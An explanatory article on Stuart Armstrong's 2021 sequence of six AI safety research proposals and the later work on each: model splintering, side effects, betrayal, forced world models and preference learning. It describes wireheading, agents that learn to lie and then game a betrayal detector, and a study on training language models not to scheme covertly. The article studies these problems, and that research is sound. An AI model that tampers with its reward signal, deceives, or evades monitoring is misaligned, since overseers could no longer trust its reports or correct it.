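# Stuart Armstrong's "AI Safety Subprojects" (2021): Six Small Research Proposals and What Became of Them

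## What did Armstrong propose in 2021, and why?

*AI Safety Subprojects* (2021) is a sequence of six short posts by Stuart Armstrong on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. Each post outlines a modest machine-learning project meant to help researchers understand a much larger problem in AI safety. Armstrong had been a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the time of his podcast interview in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he was "head boffin" at the company Aligned AI.

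The opening post went up on 17 September 2021, and the page that gathers the sequence bears the date 20 September. In order, the six are:

1. *Immobile AI makes a move*: an agent that learned its task while fixed in place gains the power to walk around, and has to work out what its old goal amounts to now.
2. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*: an agent learns which side effects to avoid from the way its surroundings normally run.
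3. *AI learns betrayal and how to avoid it*: agents playing games together learn to cooperate, then to betray one another, then to keep away from betrayal.
4. *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these*: researchers push a neural network into building a model of its world and then go looking for that model inside it.
5. *Preferences from (real and hypothetical) psychology papers*: an AI learns about human preferences from psychology research, including papers that nobody has written.
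6. *Finding the multiple ground truths of CoinRun and image classification*: an algorithm produces the several different goals that fit the same training data.

All six posts share a preamble in which Armstrong announces two research projects, one on "model splintering" and one on learning the preferences of irrational agents. He says any subproject within them should use terms familiar to conventional machine learning, interest people in that field, and have a solution that extends to the big issues in AI safety. The posts are drafts of experiments and contain no results. Armstrong warns that they are "dynamic and prone to be re-edited", because he hoped to improve the designs quickly, with readers' help, before building anything.

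The preamble explains only briefly why Armstrong wanted all three conditions at once. He wanted to solve the small problems in ways that "generalise or point to a general solution". The rest of the reasoning is fairly easy to infer. A problem in the field's own terms comes with ready-made environments and algorithms, and if it is also interesting, people with no particular concern for AI safety have a reason to work on it. But a trick that works in one toy game would meet both of those conditions and teach nobody anything about safety. Armstrong also had a reason to want experiments. He told AXRP that his mathematical framework was so general that he could easily construct toy cases where a goal extends safely to new situations and toy cases where it does not. He thought that which kind the real world resembles was "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

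The conditions do conflict. One reader of the betrayal proposal objected that conventional researchers take the environment and the scoring rule as given and compete on the learning algorithm, so changing either one to get better behaviour looks to them like cheating on the benchmark. Safety researchers, however, are often questioning the scoring rule itself. The reader conceded that this was a hard-line picture of the field, and a commenter on the fourth post took the opposite view, welcoming the proposal as a bridge between deep learning and AI safety.

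### Rewards, training and wireheading

In this literature, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its designers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and during training an algorithm adjusts the program to raise its score. Deployment is the period after training, when people use the agent, generally in situations that training did not cover.

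Reward functions go wrong easily. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. That reward was already flawed during training. Armstrong's subprojects mostly deal with a problem that is harder to spot, where the reward works well throughout training but leaves open what the agent should do afterwards.

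The best-known case is wireheading, in which an AI gets a high reward by manipulating a signal or measurement instead of bringing about what it was meant to measure. Suppose designers want an AI to lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and score it by the readings of detectors around the globe. As long as the AI can't tamper with the detectors, low readings indicate low carbon dioxide. Once it can tamper with them, it can get an excellent score without changing the atmosphere.

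### Model splintering

An agent's model of the world consists, roughly, of the features it can tell apart and its expectations about how they relate. People define goals in terms of such features. Model splintering, which Armstrong described at length in 2020, occurs when those features stop fitting because the agent's world, or its model of it, has changed.

*Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of an AI that talks to people one at a time. After each conversation, the person clicks a button to report being happy or disappointed with it, and happy clicks earn the AI a higher reward. The AI then learns to notice whether people arrive in a good mood, which improves its predictions without making the reward ambiguous. Next it learns to notice smiles, and finds that in its old data smiles and happy clicks nearly always occur together. Its training now fits both a rule that rewards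 clicks and a rule that rewards smiles. This is harmless as long as whatever increases one also increases the other. But then the AI meets people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. The two rules now favour different behaviour, and the AI cannot tell from its training data which one the designers meant.

Armstrong's formal version describes a model as a triple M = {F, E, Q}: a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model is valid, and a probability distribution Q that relates some features to others. A refined model M* covers everything that M covered and improves on it, often by adding features. A map q takes environments in M* back to environments in M by forgetting the added detail. If R is the old reward, then a new reward R* is a "refactoring" of it when

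R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every environment e* that corresponds to an old one. In the survey example, rewarding clicks is a refactoring of the original reward, and rewarding smiles very nearly is. The refinement splinters the reward when it allows two natural refactorings that disagree substantially somewhere in the wider set of environments.

If refactorings didn't have to be "natural", every reward would splinter immediately, because anyone can invent a rule such as "reward all happy clicks except the last one on Tuesday". Armstrong therefore asks for refactorings that are simple to state. He admits that his definition is full of "weaselly terms". How simple the refactorings must be and how large the disagreement must be are matters of choice, so splintering comes in degrees.

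*Reward splintering for AI design* also proposes a way to measure the degree of splintering. Each candidate reward gets a weight, which is higher if the reward matches the labelled data closely and is simple to express. The AI calculates the weighted sum of what it could achieve by maximising each candidate separately, then subtracts the best weighted sum that any single policy could achieve. Suppose clicks and smiles have equal weight, the AI could score 10 on either by pursuing it alone, and no single policy averages more than 6 across the two. The gap is then 4. A gap near zero means the ambiguity is harmless, but past some threshold the AI should treat its reward as splintered. It can then act cautiously, for instance by favouring actions that do tolerably well on all the candidates, or ask people for the labels that would best distinguish the candidates.

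Armstrong applies the same framework to changes of very different sizes. The smallest, as he told AXRP, raise questions like whether a car in a new colour is still a car. The largest are ontology changes, in which an agent's basic categories for representing the world change, as physicists' did when relativity replaced Newton's picture. Concept extrapolation is his term for extending a concept across such a change in the way people intended, and he calls it value extrapolation when the concept is a value. Sometimes a concept has one obvious successor. Energy after relativity is not quite the same concept as before, but it clearly continues the old one. Temperature split into two concepts, a quantity in physics and the felt sense of a hot day. Armstrong's favourite example of success with a moral concept is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

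He considers this problem central to AI alignment. An AI becomes more capable largely by improving its model of the world, and if its goals are still defined in terms of the old model, they no longer match its capabilities. His toy version of wireheading illustrates this. An AI earns reward for images labelled "happy", and in training every smiling face has the word "happy" written across it and every unsmiling face has "sad". Once the AI gains the ability to change the text, the expression and the word can differ, so it needs to consider that the reward could have been for either one.

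In such cases, a wireheaded reading will always fit the training data best, since it matches the signal exactly, but Armstrong conjectures that the next-best readings lie close to what people want. He reasons that an AI with a decent model of the world should connect images of happy people with real happy people far more easily than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If he is right, designers could rule out the wireheaded reading and get something acceptable from what remains. He says he has not proved the conjecture.

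Machine-learning researchers call much of this distribution shift, which occurs when the inputs a system meets in deployment come from a different distribution than its training data. Koen Holtman pressed Armstrong on the difference in a written exchange about the 2020 proposal. He gave the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, and so learns to go by colour. When it is shown a white cat, the classifier is outside its training distribution, but its features have not changed. Holtman suggested treating distribution shift as something that happens to a system, and splintering as something a learning system causes in itself by revising its model.

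Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, given that methods for one situation might well work for the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention, because designers can guard against distribution shift by improving the environment or having the agent detect unfamiliar inputs, and against splintering by changing the learning system so that dangerous revisions become less likely. He agreed that once things have gone wrong, the remedies, such as switching the agent off, may be much the same. Armstrong was more interested in what the agent could do for itself while still running.

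The survey example partly supports Holtman, because the AI discovers the rival rule about smiles by re-reading old data, with no new inputs. But the difference between the rules matters only once the AI learns of situations in which smiles and clicks diverge. In the subprojects, the two kinds of change tend to occur together, as when the immobile agent starts to walk and must interpret a three-dimensional world. Armstrong therefore lost little by treating them as one problem.

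### The preferences of irrational agents

Before an AI can extend a goal, it needs one worth extending. An obvious way to get one is to observe people and infer what they want, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The usual methods assume that people act in their own interest, perhaps with some random error. But real people err systematically. They forget, put things off, and let irrelevant numbers influence how much they will pay. An observer therefore has to infer both what a person wants and how the person turns those wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in a 2018 NeurIPS paper that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

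They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner", a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, meaning a choice of action for every situation. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Take someone who always picks tea when offered tea or coffee. At least three pairs are compatible with that:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
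|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the drink with the higher reward | +1 | −1 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the drink with the lower reward | −1 | +1 | Tea |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

An AI that adopted the anti-rational account would try to help by bringing coffee, and nothing the person had ever done would contradict that account. Watching the person for longer wouldn't provide evidence against it either, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly.

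The natural reply is that the anti-rational story is absurd, and that a sensible observer prefers simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Take the shortest program for any pair (p, R). To get a program for the opposite pair (−p, −R), add an instruction to reverse the planner and another to reverse the reward. They define the reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the two reversals cancel:

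−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The behaviour is identical and the program is only a few symbols longer. Under a preference for short programs, "this person wants R" and "this person wants the exact opposite of R" are therefore almost equally likely.

When simplicity favours one account over another, it tends to favour the wrong one. Describing the indifferent planner takes little more than describing the policy, and no compatible pair can be much shorter than that, because any pair yields the policy. An account that people would accept as reasonable has to contain more, such as how strong each bias is and why an irrelevant number distorts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture with qualitative support, such as evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one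 person. They prove the argument about reversed rewards, on the condition that the programming language can express operations like negation briefly. Someone could always design a language that expresses the true pair in a single character, but they would already have to know which pair is true.

A wrong guess could lead to a large loss. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, the paper notes that with no assumptions about the planner, for any policy an AI follows, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

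Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning still performs well on narrow, well-specified tasks, but it relies on an assumption about how people plan. They call such assumptions normative, meaning that they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake, and that observation alone cannot establish them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally. The research task is therefore to find a small set of them from which an AI could infer the rest.

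Armstrong calls this second project "value learning", and it includes the forced-models and psychology-papers subprojects. The immobile agent, the side-effects agent and the CoinRun study come under model splintering, although he notes that the side-effects study is also somewhat connected to value learning, if the ordinary state of the world carries information about what people prefer. The betrayal subproject belongs to both, because the agents first have to acquire something close to a moral value, the avoidance of betrayals that the victim would never notice, and Armstrong hoped to define it well enough that applying it in new situations would become a problem of model splintering.

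## Can agents in simulated worlds learn to extend a goal and to avoid harm and betrayal?

### The immobile agent

Armstrong set his first subproject in a world modelled on XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground where DeepMind's agents learn by playing many different games. His agent has a laser that can pick up and move nearby objects. At the start it can sweep the laser across its field of view, but it can't walk or turn its head. Black cubes drop in front of it at irregular intervals. It earns a reward for moving them to the bottom right of its view, where another agent collects them, and nothing for staying still. The agent is one link in a chain that passes cubes across the map, although its reward takes no account of the chain.

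Then the agent gains full mobility. It goes on learning how the 3D world works, but it gets no further information about its reward. While it was fixed in place, "the bottom right of the view" and "the spot where the other agent collects cubes" were the same place. Once it can turn its head, they can be different places. Armstrong names two obvious ways to extend the old goal:

- The ultra-conservative extension is to go back to the starting position, look straight ahead and carry on moving cubes with the laser.
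- The wireheaded extension is to make a black cube move down and to the right in the field of view, perhaps just by turning the head. If the agent looks up and to the left, a cube that is lying still will slide towards the bottom right.

Conservative and wireheaded behavior both fit every reward the agent has received. The conservative agent does useful work but doesn't use its new ability, and the wireheaded agent gets a perfect score without moving any cubes.

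Armstrong has four research aims. First, the agent should carry over what it learned from its single viewpoint to the 3D world, without anyone hand-coding the transition. Second, it should generate candidate reward functions, including the conservative and wireheaded ones, perhaps with a bonus for candidates that differ a lot from each other. Armstrong calls this the key aim, and his CoinRun subproject studies it separately. Third, the researchers would find out what the agent needs to pick the "true" reward from its candidates. It might ask the programmers for more information, or look for cautious behaviour that scores well on as many candidates as possible. Armstrong hoped that identifying what wireheading looks like would let researchers get the agent to avoid it explicitly. Fourth, they would analyse how the features the agent relies on change when it starts to move.

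In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah connected the proposal to inverse reward design. An agent using that method treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence about what they wanted in the situations they had in mind, and keeps a probability distribution over the rewards they might have meant. Shah warned that at least one project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had tried to scale the method up and found it hard to get working. Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, replied that Armstrong had probably used a written reward for simplicity, and that the agent could equally have learned its reward from human feedback. The agent would benefit from the explicit distribution over possible rewards, which other Bayesian methods of learning rewards also have. Shah agreed, but didn't think the Berkeley centre had experience with versions of those methods that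 use deep neural networks. So the theory for Armstrong's key aim largely existed already, and the difficulty was getting it to work in a world as rich as XLand.

Armstrong later doubted whether small examples are a good way to study ontology change. In a post of 21 October 2023, listed under his name on LessWrong's *Ontology* page, he considers an agent that makes diamonds and has only encountered carbon-12, the common form of carbon. When it gets some carbon-13, its training data fit both a rule that counts carbon-13 diamonds as good and a rule that counts them as worthless. Armstrong argues that this problem has no solution, and that any method that returns an answer relies on an extra, unstated assumption.

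He thinks goals are easier to extend in richer cases. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, it can use that purpose to decide whether carbon-13 will do. Caring about beauty or purity would also give it some guidance, as would any preferences that it or its designers have about how to extend its goals. By this argument, the immobile agent may have too little information to extend its goal. If it knew that its job was to supply the next agent in the chain, it could work out that turning its head achieves nothing. It can't infer that job from past rewards alone, so it would probably have to ask the programmers.

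Armstrong's post contains only the design, and nobody in its comments reported having built it.

### Side effects

An agent with a clear goal can still do damage while pursuing it. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on reducing such side effects, told AXRP (2021) that many of the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI can be seen as side effects. In the classic example, an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips.

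The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

new reward = R − λ × d

Here R is the original reward, d measures how far the agent's action has moved the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets the weight of that deviation. In a method called relative reachability, d is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world. Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable, and four of them include an intact vase. Breaking the vase makes those four unreachable, so d is 0.4. Suppose also that the agent gets a reward of 10 for a short route that breaks the vase and 8 for a detour that changes nothing. With λ = 2, the short route still scores higher, at 9.2 to 8. With λ = 10, it scores only 6, so the agent takes the detour.

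Two of Krakovna's test environments show what such a formula leaves out. In the sushi environment, an agent has to reach a star and passes a conveyor belt carrying a sushi roll that somebody wants to eat, which it should leave on the belt. In the vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will smash unless the agent takes it off. The agent should rescue the vase and not put it back afterwards, even though putting it back would return the world to its baseline and so reduce the measured deviation. Both belts carry an object towards an irreversible end, so a rule against irreversible change would favour rescuing both objects, while a rule against interfering would favour leaving both alone. People want the vase rescued and the sushi eaten, a difference that the physics of the two scenes doesn't explain.

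Armstrong thought the existing penalties were too "syntactic" because they penalize an agent for moving too far from a baseline, whether or not the change matters to anyone. He wanted a more "semantic" method that would work out which side effects are undesirable and how much each one matters, since an agent in the real world can't avoid them all. He also thought researchers could make progress by having the agent look at what typically happens, without first giving it a full account of human values. For example, people often eat the sushi they order, and they rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts.

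He planned to generate many environments like these two and run several copies of each, some with the AI, some with simulated "humans" and some with other artificial agents. The environments might all belong to one large world, like a giant game of Second Life. This world runs adequately without the AI's interference, in that the "humans" eat their sushi and don't smash too many vases. The AI gets a task such as cleaning or transporting things, and while doing it learns what is acceptable from how the world's features correlate and change. The programmers supply these features, so the AI doesn't have to discover them.

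Armstrong expected the first version to be far too conservative. He mentions an AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep pain after its operations at the usual level. The next step would be to make the agent less conservative without losing the protection, and later subprojects would replace the ready-made features with data from real people. The surgeon example points to a weakness in the whole approach. Pain after surgery is common even though nobody wants it, so what usually happens is only a rough guide to what people want.

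Shah asked how this would differ from inverse reinforcement learning. He said that even if the AI never sees people carry out its particular task, designers can combine the preferences it infers with a separate statement of the goal. He had effectively done this already in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), which used the initial state of an environment to infer which side effects an agent should avoid and how people would like things organised. The algorithm worked in small proof-of-concept environments, but Shah conceded that the way it combined the goal with the inferred preferences wasn't very principled. Armstrong replied that he wanted to see how far such approaches could go, which suggests that he saw his proposal more as an extension of this work than as an alternative to it.

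Fabian Schimpf and Lukas Fluri worked on this topic at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which newcomers work on open problems. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open* lists Armstrong among the mentors who would propose and supervise the problems, and Schimpf and Fluri thank him for discussion and feedback. Their post, dated 6 May 2022 on LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page, asks whether existing methods could work outside toy environments at all. They did not build the populated world Armstrong had proposed.

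Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method needs to meet three requirements before anyone uses it in the real world. It should come with safety guarantees before the agent first acts there. It has to cope with chaotic environments that the agent can only partly observe. And it must not block every high-impact action, because some drastic ones may be necessary. They judged three methods against these requirements: relative reachability; attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals; and future tasks, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping possible later tasks achievable.

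| Method | Guarantees before first use | Partial observation | Tells good high-impact actions from bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | None; evidence only from small gridworlds | Needs to observe everything | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Some, including how to choose a safe level of impact | Formally needs to observe everything, but may work without | No |
| Future tasks | None; evidence only from small gridworlds | Needs to observe everything, and prediction errors build up from the start | No |

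All three methods have trouble with the first requirement because they need a warm-up period in which the agent learns the quantities that go into the penalty. Quantities learned in a simulation may be wrong for the real world, and if the agent learns them in the real world instead, nothing protects people in the meantime. Armstrong's agent would partly avoid this problem because it could learn much by watching others before it acts, but it would still be learning in a simulation.

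Schimpf and Fluri also suspect that another agent could disable the future-tasks method. It calculates its bonus by simulating a world in which the agent has always been idle. Suppose somebody in that world builds a hostile AI that destroys the Earth. No later tasks are achievable there, so the bonus falls to zero and the real agent goes back to maximising its original, unsafe reward. This would happen even if the real agent had prevented anyone from building the hostile AI.

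Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments and say they offer only arguments and intuition. Their requirement about high-impact actions is the most debatable. It assumes that people will want an AI to take drastic steps on their behalf, for instance to stop someone else's dangerous AI. Schimpf and Fluri admit that this may not match what others want from advanced systems. The other two requirements don't depend on that assumption.

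### Betrayal

The third subproject deals with deliberate harm to other agents. Armstrong proposed XLand games that mix cooperation with competition, modified so that the players can develop a way to communicate. The researchers would let the agents learn to cooperate, get them to mislead and betray one another, and then try to make them avoid doing so. Armstrong wanted to define betrayal and train AIs away from it, instead of defining trustworthiness and training AIs towards it as earlier projects had tried to do. One commenter asked why this should be easier and said the post didn't make that clear.

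Armstrong distinguishes open betrayal, which the other players notice, from hidden betrayal, which they don't. An agent may avoid open betrayal for purely selfish reasons, because its victims may retaliate or stop trusting it. An agent that also avoids hidden betrayal, which nobody punishes because nobody notices it, is behaving as if it cared about not betraying others. He therefore considers this the closest thing in the experiment to a moral value, "a virtue, in fact".

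The agents would have to identify a cluster of behaviours for each kind of betrayal. The researchers could then penalise agents for approaching the boundary of that concept of betrayal, with a penalty that rises as they get closer. The researchers could also make some agents far more powerful and knowledgeable than the rest, to see whether those agents still behave well when the others can no longer hold them to account.

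Armstrong hoped this approach would overcome the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. When designers forbid a harmful behaviour, a capable agent tends to find the most similar behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. If they forbid false statements, for example, it may mislead with true ones. If the agents understood hidden betrayal well enough, an unfamiliar case would become a problem of model splintering, which is better than having an agent search its rules for gaps. He was less sure of this subproject than of the others and said he didn't know whether it would succeed.

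Koen Holtman objected that conventional researchers would see changing the environment or the rewards as cheating. His example was an XLand game in which two players compete to move a cube into opposite zones. If the players learn to betray each other, and a researcher may not change the game's physics or the players' rewards, the only option left is to alter the learning algorithm so that it no longer finds the best treacherous strategy. Holtman thought the same researchers would see this as deliberately damaging an algorithm whose purpose is to find the best strategy.

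Holtman favoured changing the physics and the rewards. He expected players to take turns winning if they met repeatedly and a quick win earned more than a slow one. This arrangement might survive large differences in ability, because a weaker player could still delay a stronger one. He also suspected that game theorists had already studied much of this, and warned against spending months on experiments when a few hours of reading might answer the question. His changes might well produce cooperation by rewarding it, but an agent could still gain from a betrayal that its victim never notices, which was the case Armstrong cared about most.

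A second team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp worked on the betrayal proposal. Its final presentation in June, *Learning and Penalizing Betrayal* (2022), describes three planned environments. In one, agents announce their intentions and choose partners, and an agent commits betrayal if it acts differently from what it announced. The developer of this environment had been too busy and had found the work unexpectedly hard, but planned to continue full time over the summer.

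Another was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows its own future payoffs but not its opponent's. In the team's two-round example, players who cooperate throughout earn 9 and 10 in total. If they negotiate a deal in which each exploits the other in the round that matters most to it, they earn 11 and 12. But the player who exploits first can then break the deal in the second round, which raises its own total to 12 and cuts its partner's to 6. The person working on this got stuck and moved on to a more philosophical question, which most of the remaining slides cover.

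The last environment, a game about finding food, was in late development and had a four-month plan. It became Pittaras (2022), *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal*. The paper credits Armstrong with proposing the project and giving feedback. Pittaras says on a web page titled *AI Safety Activities* that the paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety and that the code is public.

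Each agent in the game has a small grid containing food. It can see every grid except its own, so the agents depend on one another for directions. An agent that fails to eat becomes hungry, and hunger garbles the messages it sends. At the start of each round, the game scatters the remaining food at random across all the grids. This gives an agent a reason to lie, because food that its opponent fails to find may later turn up in the liar's grid. But lying too often starves the opponent, which makes the opponent's directions useless.

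Pittaras tested the game with two agents on grids of five tiles. Alice learned by trial and error over 100,000 steps, while Bob always told the truth. A message from Alice counted as betrayal if, before hunger distorted it, it pointed Bob to a tile with no food. That definition would also count an untrained agent sending nonsense as a traitor. But Alice's betrayals increased as she trained, and she came to earn more per step than Bob, so ignorance can't be the main explanation, and she had learned that lying benefited her.

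Pittaras then ran the trained agent for 500 episodes and recorded 33 features of its play, such as hunger, rewards and messages sent. A small neural network trained on these records learned to detect betrayal, but far from reliably. Its F1 score was 68.35%, against 49.36% for a baseline that guessed from probabilities. F1 combines how many betrayals a detector catches with how often the turns it flags are betrayals, and Pittaras averaged it over betrayals and honest turns.

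The attempt to stop betrayal went worse. When Pittaras subtracted the detector's estimated probability of betrayal from the agents' reward, they appeared to game the detector, bringing their betrayal scores close to zero. Pittaras suspected that the 33 features didn't capture deception precisely enough. Such gaming is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem, here in a game with only five tiles. The experiment also provides little evidence about the difference between open and hidden betrayal, because Alice had nothing to gain by hiding what she did when Bob could neither learn from being cheated nor retaliate.

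Developers of large language models face the same problem with much more capable systems. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an attempt, in collaboration with OpenAI, to train o3 and o4-mini not to scheme, meaning not to covertly pursue misaligned goals. This is hard because a model that has learned to hide its misconduct can look the same to evaluators as one that has stopped.

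## Can an AI learn what people value from mental models and psychology papers?

### Forced models

Armstrong thinks human values lie at least partly in mental models. People picture what might happen and judge the outcomes good or bad, so an AI can't learn what they value without access to those pictures. In *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these*, he suggested that researchers practise on neural networks first, because brains are messy.

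The difficulty was finding suitable networks. Most game-playing agents are model-free, meaning that training teaches them to choose actions directly and no component exists to predict what will happen. In the exceptions, the designers install the model as a separate component, so they already know where it is. Armstrong wanted to make an ordinary network build a model somewhere inside itself, in terms that people could partly understand. He described two ways of doing it:

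- The network plays a game and also answers questions about features that the researchers chose in advance, such as how many spaceships are on the screen. Training rewards both tasks and heavily penalises complexity. Because one set of categories is simpler than two, the network may come to play the game using the categories it needs for its answers.
- The network sees the game but doesn't play it. It advises a second player that can respond only to the chosen features, so it has to translate what it sees into those features.

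Ideally the researchers wouldn't have to specify the features at all. Armstrong thought GPT-3 and similar networks might already contain something like an internal model.

The researchers would then look for the model. Armstrong had in mind a tool like OpenAI's Microscope, which shows what each neuron in an image classifier responds to. He had three aims. The first was to learn how feasible it is to force a network to build a model. The second was to learn how easily researchers can find the model and what it is like, including whether it is localised or spread out, whether it is stable, and whether the network reuses it for other purposes. The third was to see whether the results suggest further research or apply directly to dealings between AIs and people. Repeating the search in networks with different designs would show which findings hold generally.

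One commenter objected that a model is for predicting the future, and that counting the spaceships on a screen takes only pattern recognition. Armstrong's second method doesn't test for prediction either, since the adviser translates only the current state of the game. The commenter proposed looking for a part of the network whose activity predicts the later activity of the spaceship counter. Researchers could create such a part by dividing the network in two and training one half to predict what the other will do next. Armstrong said he might use the idea.

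Another commenter thought the brain does have a labelled model component, in the sense that each synapse either belongs to it or doesn't. The commenter therefore thought researchers would learn more from a system like MuZero, which has an explicit model, and that they probably won't have the brain scanners to repeat the search in people. Armstrong doubted that the boundary was so clear, since people feel vertigo, react to pain and often drive to work without consciously modelling anything. He hoped that by the time such scanners exist, researchers will know what to look for. His rule of thumb was that anything closer to Q-learning isn't model-based. In Q-learning, an agent learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action in each situation.

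The commenter who had welcomed the post as a bridge to deep learning also worried that the research might bring powerful AI sooner, because better models let agents plan and generalise. Armstrong thanked the commenter for "lots of useful thoughts" but didn't address this concern.

The same commenter predicted that agents which learn only a policy don't contain good models of their environments. Their example was a standard exercise where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent can succeed by moving the cart left when the pole leans left and right when it leans right. That rule works for a range of masses, so nobody could work out the pole's mass from the agent's policy.

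### Models that nobody forced

Later work leaves this prediction standing for simple tasks but contradicts it for agents that can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. Their world has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, the agent observes all of it, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal may consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose the agent achieves every goal of this kind with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Then its choices alone are enough to estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

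√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals is enough to estimate the transition's probability, P, to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5) is enough for the same accuracy if it can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 35% of the time. The agent must pull the lever 20 times, and its first action commits it to the goal of the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. As k rises, a perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 7, which shows that it puts the probability of the door opening on each pull at about 7 in 20.

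Richens and colleagues also proved that agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action need no model. Neither theorem covers the cart-and-pole agent, because it has a long task but only one goal, so the theorems don't refute the commenter's example. The main theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, and Richens and colleagues say it doesn't establish that the agent uses one to plan.

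*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it, and after the first action it can do as well as possible by moving at random. An agent can therefore "contain a model" in this sense without having anything like the mental models Armstrong had in mind.

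Armstrong's rule of thumb about Q-learning has held up less well. If an agent has only one goal, its scores may not be enough to work out how its world behaves. In a maze, two squares equally far from the exit get the same value. If the agent also learns to reach other places, the two squares will usually differ in their distance from some of them. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, trained a simulated robot arm to bring its fingertip to four positions, then found the model of the arm's movements that best fitted its scores. The scores were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were almost optimal at reaching target velocities, although the original agent had trained only on positions. The commenter's prediction was about agents without such scores, and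 the method doesn't apply to them.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, came closer to testing it. They trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, using PPO, a common method that directly adjusts the policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions. PPO also trains a "critic" that estimates future reward. They edited scenes from the game and recorded how the critic's estimate changed. An agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of cases the critic gave a higher value to a scene with both the diamond and the pickaxe than to any version lacking one or both. The critic had therefore learned more than that diamonds are good. But the critic only helps to train the policy, and the experiment doesn't show whether the policy had learned the same rule.

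The best evidence on Armstrong's own terms comes from researchers who looked inside an agent and altered what they found. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. They guessed that the agent represents, for each square of the board, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Simple classifiers called linear probes could read both directions far better from the agent's internal activity than from the board itself. Together, the agent's predictions formed a plan that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The plan improved when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before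 moving.

They then changed the internal activity to represent a longer route than the agent would normally choose. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the longer way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size produced those results in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

This goes a long way towards Armstrong's second aim, for one agent. The agent stores its plan for each square at the matching position in the network, although the information appears in all three layers. The network's design probably helped, because its layers have the same eight-by-eight layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a second game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Evaluating plans is the part closest to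 grading outcomes as good or bad, but their evidence that the agent does this consists mainly of examples. They also had to guess the right concepts before they could look for them, which is much easier for Sokoban than for a person's picture of a good life.

### Psychology papers

Armstrong counts people's judgements of one another, such as whether somebody is being irrational, as part of their mental models. An AI that sees only behaviour lacks these judgements, so it can't separate preferences from mistakes. Learning them by watching people would be hard, because the AI would have to notice that one person is acting and another is reacting, work out how the second person interprets the first, and know to treat that interpretation as correct.

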